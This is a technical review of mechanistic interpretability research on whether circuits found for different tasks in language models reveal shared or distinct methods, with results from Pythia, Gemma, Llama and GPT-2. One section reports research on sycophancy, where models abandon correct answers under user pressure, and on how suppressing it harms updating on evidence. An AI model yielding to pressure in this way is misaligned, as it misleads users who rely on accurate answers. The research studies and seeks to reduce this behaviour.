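Two tasks' circuits overlap much less when they are made of neurons rather than larger components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for addition and another task contain 89 distinct components between them on average, and share 26. At the level of neurons, they contain about 3,200 and share 51. Across all five models, only the two ARC tasks have neuron circuits that overlap by more than 0.19. Ablating a task's neuron circuit substantially harms that task, so the low overlap doesn't simply come from selecting irrelevant neurons.

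Neuron circuits are much less consistent from prompt to prompt than component circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of neurons that recur on at least half of a task's prompts is only 9.4% of the number selected for each prompt. For components, the figure is 91% to 100%, partly because almost every circuit in that model consists of nearly all its MLP blocks. A component circuit may show little of what distinguishes one task from another, and a neuron circuit may leave out much of what the model does on a particular prompt.

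Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a likely explanation when they repeated the test in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half the prompts also had no effect on accuracy, but removing each prompt's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. Comparing another task's features with the recurring ones would therefore mostly measure their overlap with the template.

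Sparse features did not solve the wider problem. Their average specificity gap in Gemma-2-2B was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, about the same as the 29.7% for neurons, and they were only slightly more consistent. Superposition may still matter, because the autoencoders failed to capture up to 53% of the variation in a layer's activations. The researchers left the rest in place when they removed features, so it could still carry information for either task.

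Li and Subramani tested no models above 4 billion parameters, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found specific neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It used attribution patching on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, these sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

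When the researchers then corrupted one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Shared neurons are clearly informative here, but tasks in the same domain can also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. For example, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, which could raise the overlap even though the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning between prompts.

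### Why a bare overlap figure means little

Li and Subramani's EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. Overlap therefore can't directly measure how much machinery two tasks share, because a task would then have less in common with itself than with another task. The difference more likely reflects each method's tendency to select certain components. For instance, EAP-IG circuits tend to lie earlier in the network than RelP circuits.

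The measured overlap between tasks also depends on how many prompts a component must appear on to be counted. With RelP, the overlap falls from about 0.38 when the threshold is half the prompts to nearly zero when it is all of them. It changes much less with EAP-IG. Someone could therefore use the same models and tasks to argue for heavy sharing or for almost none.

The ranking of task pairs should be more reliable than the size of the overlap, because the same biases affect every pair. The two ARC tasks, for example, have a high overlap with both methods. But the ranking can also be wrong. In Gemma 2, EAP-IG found identical circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification, a higher overlap than it found between the ARC tasks in any model. The Gemma models answered only 57% and 64% of the Boolean questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. A circuit for a task that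 a model can barely do may contain little besides general-purpose components.

The 78% overlap between the name and colour circuits in GPT-2 Medium is better evidence of a shared method because Merullo and colleagues also changed the attention of particular heads and showed that later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. The overlap alone, though high, could have come from heads that many tasks need.

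### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

The difference between sharing components and sharing a method matters for efforts to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might change its answer. A model yields if it abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees without offering evidence, and it updates if it corrects a wrong answer after seeing good evidence. A developer would want to reduce yielding without also reducing updating.

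Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned to resist pressure, and each was tested on four sets of questions. Training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 cases, but in nine of those 12 the model became worse at updating on at least one measure. The clearest case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset. Its yielding rate fell by 32.9 points, but its updating rate fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when the user presented it as their own claim. On maths problems, training the same model to update raised its rate of updating from a reference note by 15.0 points, but also raised its yielding rate by 11.7.

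To look for a cause, Ma and colleagues used attribution patching to find the neurons and heads that mattered most for each behaviour. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model and dataset. Two random sets of 50 neurons would share less than 0.03%. On one dataset, the behaviours also shared 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads.

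Ma and colleagues checked the scores with real patches. They ran the model without any feedback and replaced the activations of the yielding components with values from a run in which the user applied pressure. For the updating components, they used values from a run that included evidence. The top 5,000 components recovered 63% to 85% of the shift that the feedback normally causes, while random sets recovered almost nothing. This shows that each set matters for its own behaviour but, as they acknowledge, not that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

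The overlap may have a simpler explanation. Both sets of scores compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so components that handle any follow-up message could rank highly in both. Both messages also usually favour an answer, because the user suggests a wrong one and the evidence supports the right one. The shared components might just identify the answer that the latest message favours. This would be a real shared mechanism and would explain the side effects of training, but it would have little to do with deference or weighing evidence. Scoring the response to a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would help to separate these possibilities.

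Some results suggest that yielding to pressure and updating are at least partly separable. On questions about little-known people and things, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by 9.6 to 11.3 points. Ma and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to encourage or discourage a behaviour. They counted a setting as selective if it improved both measures of updating without increasing yielding. Making the vectors for the two behaviours perpendicular raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. But the test set has only 120 questions, and several of the improvements in updating were only 1.3 or 1.5 points, each equivalent to a single question.

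### What overlap is good for

Li and Subramani point out that low specificity is a defect only if we expect each task to have its own circuit. A model that can apply the same retrieval operation to names, numbers and truth values may generalise better than one that learns a separate operation for each. Components that every task uses are therefore worth studying, even if they don't help distinguish one task from another.

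Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, give an example of reuse that does correspond to a common behaviour. If a prompt mentions that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, a model becomes more likely to name Tokyo when it then completes a sentence about the capital of China. For each of 19 kinds of relation, such as capitals, colours and parts of objects, Zheng and Shi looked for the 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal best reduced this effect. On average, each set shared about 33 heads with a set found for all the relations together, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Removing the general set reduced the effect for all four families of relations, while removing 80 heads that the individual searches rarely found barely changed it.

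Overlap can also help predict side effects. If two behaviours depend on the same weights, changing those weights for one may alter the other, whether or not they share a method. For this purpose, knowing where the components are is often more useful than knowing what they do. But a component that helps with many tasks isn't necessarily the most harmful to change. When Zheng and Shi removed their general set of heads, the model completed ordinary facts about as well as before. Removing the sets for individual relations did more damage on average, perhaps because the searches for those sets also picked up heads that retrieve the facts themselves.

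### Controls for general-purpose sharing

The most useful control is a group of unrelated tasks with prompts and answers in the same format as the pair under study. A researcher can then calculate

excess harm = fall on A without B's circuit − average fall on A without an unrelated circuit

Suppose removing task B's circuit lowers accuracy on task A by 40 points. If removing unrelated circuits of the same size lowers it by 38, A and B probably share little beyond general-purpose components. If removing unrelated circuits lowers it by only 5, A and B share something more specific. Subtracting the value for unrelated circuits also works for overlap and attribution similarity.

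The overlap between unrelated tasks is a stricter baseline than the overlap between random selections of neurons. In the study of 46 tasks, tasks from different domains had a 3.0% overlap, about 60 times what two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons would give, so almost every pair of tasks would look related against the random baseline.

The removal should also be small enough that the model can still do some of the tasks, because the effects of removing different circuits can't be compared if accuracy always falls to zero. Restoring components in a damaged model avoids this problem. *Weight Patching* (2026) restored 2,000 neurons located for one instruction-following task, then tested the model on six such tasks. Recovery was usually greatest on the original task but extended partly to the others, which suggests that the tasks share some but not all of their components.

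Another control leaves out the common core before comparing the circuits. Zheng and Shi found 80 heads for each family of relations, then replaced any that also belonged to their general set with lower-ranked heads. On average, removing the original 80 heads reversed 1.306 times the harm done by the distracting sentence, and removing the new 80 reversed 0.959 times that harm. They conclude that heads from the general set account for much of the effect that had looked family-specific.

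Some of this fall probably occurred because the replacement heads had lower ranks. Leaving out the same number of high-ranking heads from outside the general set would show how much. In one of the four families, recovery rose slightly, from 0.943 to 0.997, so the general heads can't have been essential to the effect there.

The tasks used to define the core matter just as much. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether addition and subtraction share a method. If the core is defined as the components that all arithmetic tasks share, removing it could also remove any method the two have in common. The core should instead come from tasks that use the same format but don't involve arithmetic, such as copying a number from the prompt.

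## Why two tasks can use the same method with different circuits

Low overlap between two circuits can be as misleading as high overlap. A circuit search returns one set of edges that works, but a model may contain many such sets. Two searches can therefore return different circuits even when the model uses the same method for both tasks.

### One copying task with rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. The words don't form meaningful text, so the model can only copy the answer from earlier in the prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

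The researchers counted how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text, sorted the words into four frequency bands and matched the bands for word length. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band. In a fifth, they came from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. For each condition, the researchers ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time using real patches, on three separate sets of prompts. Repeating this for five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

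The table gives the average Jaccard overlap of the circuits' edges and the share of prompts on which a circuit predicts the target.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
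| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlap by 0.366, while two circuits for the same band overlap by only 0.385. Changing the band lowers the overlap by between 0.013 and 0.032, which is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". A researcher who found only one circuit per band could mistake the low overlap for evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

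### The edges that most circuits share

Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. The edges found in all five form a universal core, which by itself recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A larger core of edges found in at least three conditions recovers at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

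The universal core includes many of the induction heads that do the copying, along with the previous-token heads they depend on. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer belong to the universal core. This is good evidence of a shared method because it shows what the heads do as well as where they are.

Edges found in only one condition seem to matter very little. By themselves they achieve 0% accuracy, and only about 1% of them appear in all three searches for their condition. Adding one band's specific edges to the universal core improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose 73.3 percentage points on other bands and 75.6 on the edges' own band.

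Those gains are puzzlingly large for edges that contribute almost nothing elsewhere in the study. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core, including those that two, three or four conditions share. If so, it confirms that whole circuits transfer between bands but provides little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

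Circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the corrupted activations they used outside the circuit, because it vanished when they used zeros instead. But zeros reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, which left no advantage to measure. With average activations, the gains in Pythia-1.4b were 14.1 points on the edges' own band and 9.3 on the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but the circuits could still be slightly specialized.

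A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The models chose between "is" and "are" after a sentence in which a second noun, nearer the verb, differed in number from the subject. Band-specific edges kept 94% to 99% of their benefit on other bands, and only one of the five models had a significant advantage, of 1.9 points, when a circuit was used on its own band.

### Swapping internal states

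Circuits that give the same answers could still represent information differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a model on a prompt from one band, saved the residual stream at the final position, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. If the model can use the inserted state, it should output the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and their success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

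This test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used the layer where the swap worked best. In Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, that was the last layer. Replacing the entire state there replaces the model's output, so the swap would succeed even if the two prompts required completely different methods. In the two largest models, only two layers remained after the swap, and the model had probably already computed the answer by then.

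A swap earlier in the computation would be more informative. For example, a researcher could replace only the signal that determines where the induction heads attend, then check whether the model copies from the new position. If the swap worked equally well between rare and common words, the model would be using the same intermediate information for both.

The study did find one real effect of word frequency. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each of Pythia-1.4b's 24 layers, the prediction settled about seven layers later for rare words than for common ones. Two tasks could therefore use the same method but have different layer profiles, because the model needs more layers to reach the answer in one of them.

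### A control with two different rules

To test whether their comparison could detect a difference in method, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the last token, or ignore the other tokens and look up the answer in a table memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different answers.

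Seven of ten trained models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads from the later layers disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for any circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The circuits differed clearly in all six models. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, and adding one rule's specific edges to the shared core did not help with the other rule. The same procedure can therefore detect a difference in method this large.

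It may miss subtler differences. Copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised table are very different methods, and the researchers excluded the one model that used attention for both. They also didn't try the residual-stream swap on these models. A swap in the last layer would probably succeed here too, since both rules end by choosing an output token.

The main experiment also did not test specialization at two finer levels of detail:

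- **Token positions.** ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so the model could use the same edge at different positions for rare and common words. Attribution scores showed a slight difference of this kind, but the researchers did not search for position-specific circuits.
- **Features inside a component.** Two bands could use different signals within the same head or MLP block, and a circuit made of whole components would not show it.

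### How one model can yield several circuits

In the earlier toy circuit, either of two components, A or B, is enough for the behaviour. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still works, and then it has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Both resulting circuits can perform the task, but their overlap is 0.

Even when the testing order is fixed, the choice between A and B can depend on the sample of prompts. Suppose ACDC tests A first and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than 0.0010. If removing A changes the output by 0.0009 on one sample, ACDC removes A and keeps B. If the change is 0.0011 on another sample, it keeps A and can then remove B.

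The Pythia circuits show signs of such arbitrary choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all the edges with EAP-IG and set the cutoff at the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. Between 59% and 84% of the edges found in only one condition fell below the cutoff, compared with 20% to 32% of the universal edges. The searches therefore differ mostly in edges that also rank lower under EAP-IG.

A and B could be parallel routes that both carry information in the undamaged model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Llama-2 7B, where several routes supply the answer during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text. Or B could be a backup that does little until A stops working and then compensates for it, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect.

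Backup components make it risky to treat all working circuits as equally good explanations. A circuit that contains the backup but not the main component may perform the task perfectly, but it describes how the model works after the main component is removed rather than how it normally works. A researcher can distinguish the main component from the backup by measuring each one's contribution in the intact model and again after removing the other.

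The Pythia models probably don't contain a complete second route for copying. Removing any one of the 75 circuits while leaving everything else intact reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, whereas a fully separate route would have survived the removal. The alternative circuits must therefore share some essential edges, which fits the finding that most circuits have a common core.

### Why the top-ranked edges may not form a working circuit

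In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits kept at most 15% of the full model's accuracy. They needed two to five times as many edges as the ACDC circuits to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

One reason appears in the toy circuit, where EAP-IG gives A and B the same score of ½, so both fall on the same side of the cutoff. If they fall below it, the circuit leaves out both and fails, although keeping either would have been enough. ACDC avoids this by measuring B again after removing A, whereas a ranking uses scores that are measured only once.

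Ranking edges by score can also cut a component off from its inputs. Suppose a head has one outgoing edge with a score of 10 and receives its information through ten edges with scores of 1 each. With a cutoff of 5, the circuit keeps the outgoing edge but loses all ten incoming ones, so the outgoing edge is useless because the head no longer receives its information.

Comparing two circuits that can't perform their own tasks doesn't show whether the tasks use different methods, so it makes sense to check each circuit's faithfulness on its own task before interpreting the overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this by enlarging the EAP-IG circuits until they recovered at least half of the full model's accuracy. A circuit's advantage on its own band was still at most 4.6 percentage points, so the lack of clear specialization doesn't depend on using ACDC.

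### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

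Some of these 85 circuits may use the same method, because if a circuit still works after gaining an unnecessary edge, the larger version counts as another circuit. But the researchers also tried to explain each circuit as a combination of logic gates, and found an average of about 536 explanations per circuit that fitted the neurons' activations. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate steps.

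Larger networks had more possible explanations. The median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had only one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

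Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but their experiments show a limit of the swapping test. They took two algorithms for XOR and swapped neurons' values to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate variables. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, in many different places. An explanation that passes is therefore consistent with the network's behaviour, but it may not be the only one that is.

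### Noise in the scores

Circuits can also differ just because the scores are noisy. In a study of repeated runs, Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of individual edges in GPT-2 small with real patches rather than gradient estimates. An edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. So some of the variation comes from the model itself, and gradient estimates add more.

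The circuits from their bootstrap samples also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, on average, so many of the differences between these circuits may be errors rather than equally good alternatives. The researchers note that instability is consistent with a task having several valid circuits but does not prove that it has them.

With enough prompts, the same search should return nearly the same circuit every time, because the averages barely change from sample to sample. This stability doesn't prove that no other circuit would work. In the toy example, a search that always tested A first would always keep B, even though a circuit with A instead would also work. Changing the search method or the order of its tests can reveal alternatives that more data would not.

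### When the unit of comparison decides the answer

Two circuits can be identical at one level of detail and different at another. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds a short sentence saying that Mary was happy before the part of the John and Mary prompt where John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the rule of dropping the repeated name no longer works. GPT-2 small still predicts "Mary" over "John", although the mean logit difference falls from 3.48 to 2.12. In a second version, which mentions Mary three times, the difference falls to 1.23.

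The researchers then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original, so the component overlap was 100%. The number of edges rose from 110 to 120 with one extra mention of Mary and to 130 with two, which gives edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The added edges run from the extra mentions of Mary to heads already in the original circuit.

The model uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt, but some heads receive information from more places on some kinds than on others. Whether the circuit is the same therefore depends on what counts as part of a circuit. If the search had merged token positions, as most do, the extra edges might not have counted as new.

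The choice between edges and components also matters in transfer tests. In the Pythia experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the universal core once with only its selected edges and once with every outgoing edge of its components. The second version was 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate. The core looks nearly complete when judged by its components, but its selected edges leave out much of what the model needs.

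Nainani and colleagues also found that good transfer can be an artefact of the test. The original circuit achieved a logit difference of 2.72 on the first changed prompt and 3.17 on the second, well above the full model's. They tested the circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations, including the paths from the extra mentions of Mary. The heads that detect repeated names could then respond only to John, which revealed the correct name. In the full model, at least one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name divides its attention between the two names.

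### Tests to run before concluding that the methods differ

The first step is to repeat the search on new prompts for each task. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. If circuits for different tasks overlap about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one task, the low overlap is not evidence that the tasks use different methods. Keeping only the edges that recur in most searches gives a more stable circuit for the later tests, but its faithfulness should be checked again.

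The next step is to run each task's circuit on the other task, in both directions because the results can differ. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words answered 92.1% of prompts with common words correctly, while circuits for common words answered only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words correctly. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains much of the gap. If circuits transfer well in both directions, that is strong evidence that low overlap doesn't reflect a difference in method, provided that the ablation doesn't reveal the answer. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because a circuit can contain the right method but lack the edges needed for the other task's prompt or output format.

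Swapping intermediate information between two tasks can help determine whether they use the same method. Suppose both tasks seem to involve finding a repeated name, but the model must then give the other name in the first task and say whether any name was repeated in the second. A researcher could transfer the signal that marks the repetition from one task to the other, before the model has computed either answer, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The same swap between two prompts for one task shows the best result to expect, and a swap between tasks known to use different methods shows whether the test can fail.

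If the swap works within each task but fails between them, and neither circuit transfers to the other task although both are faithful on their own, it is reasonable to conclude that the tasks use different methods. When a self-report is accurate but attribution similarity is low, the swap is the most useful of these tests, because a choice and a report have such different outputs that their circuits might not transfer even if both use the same stored preference.
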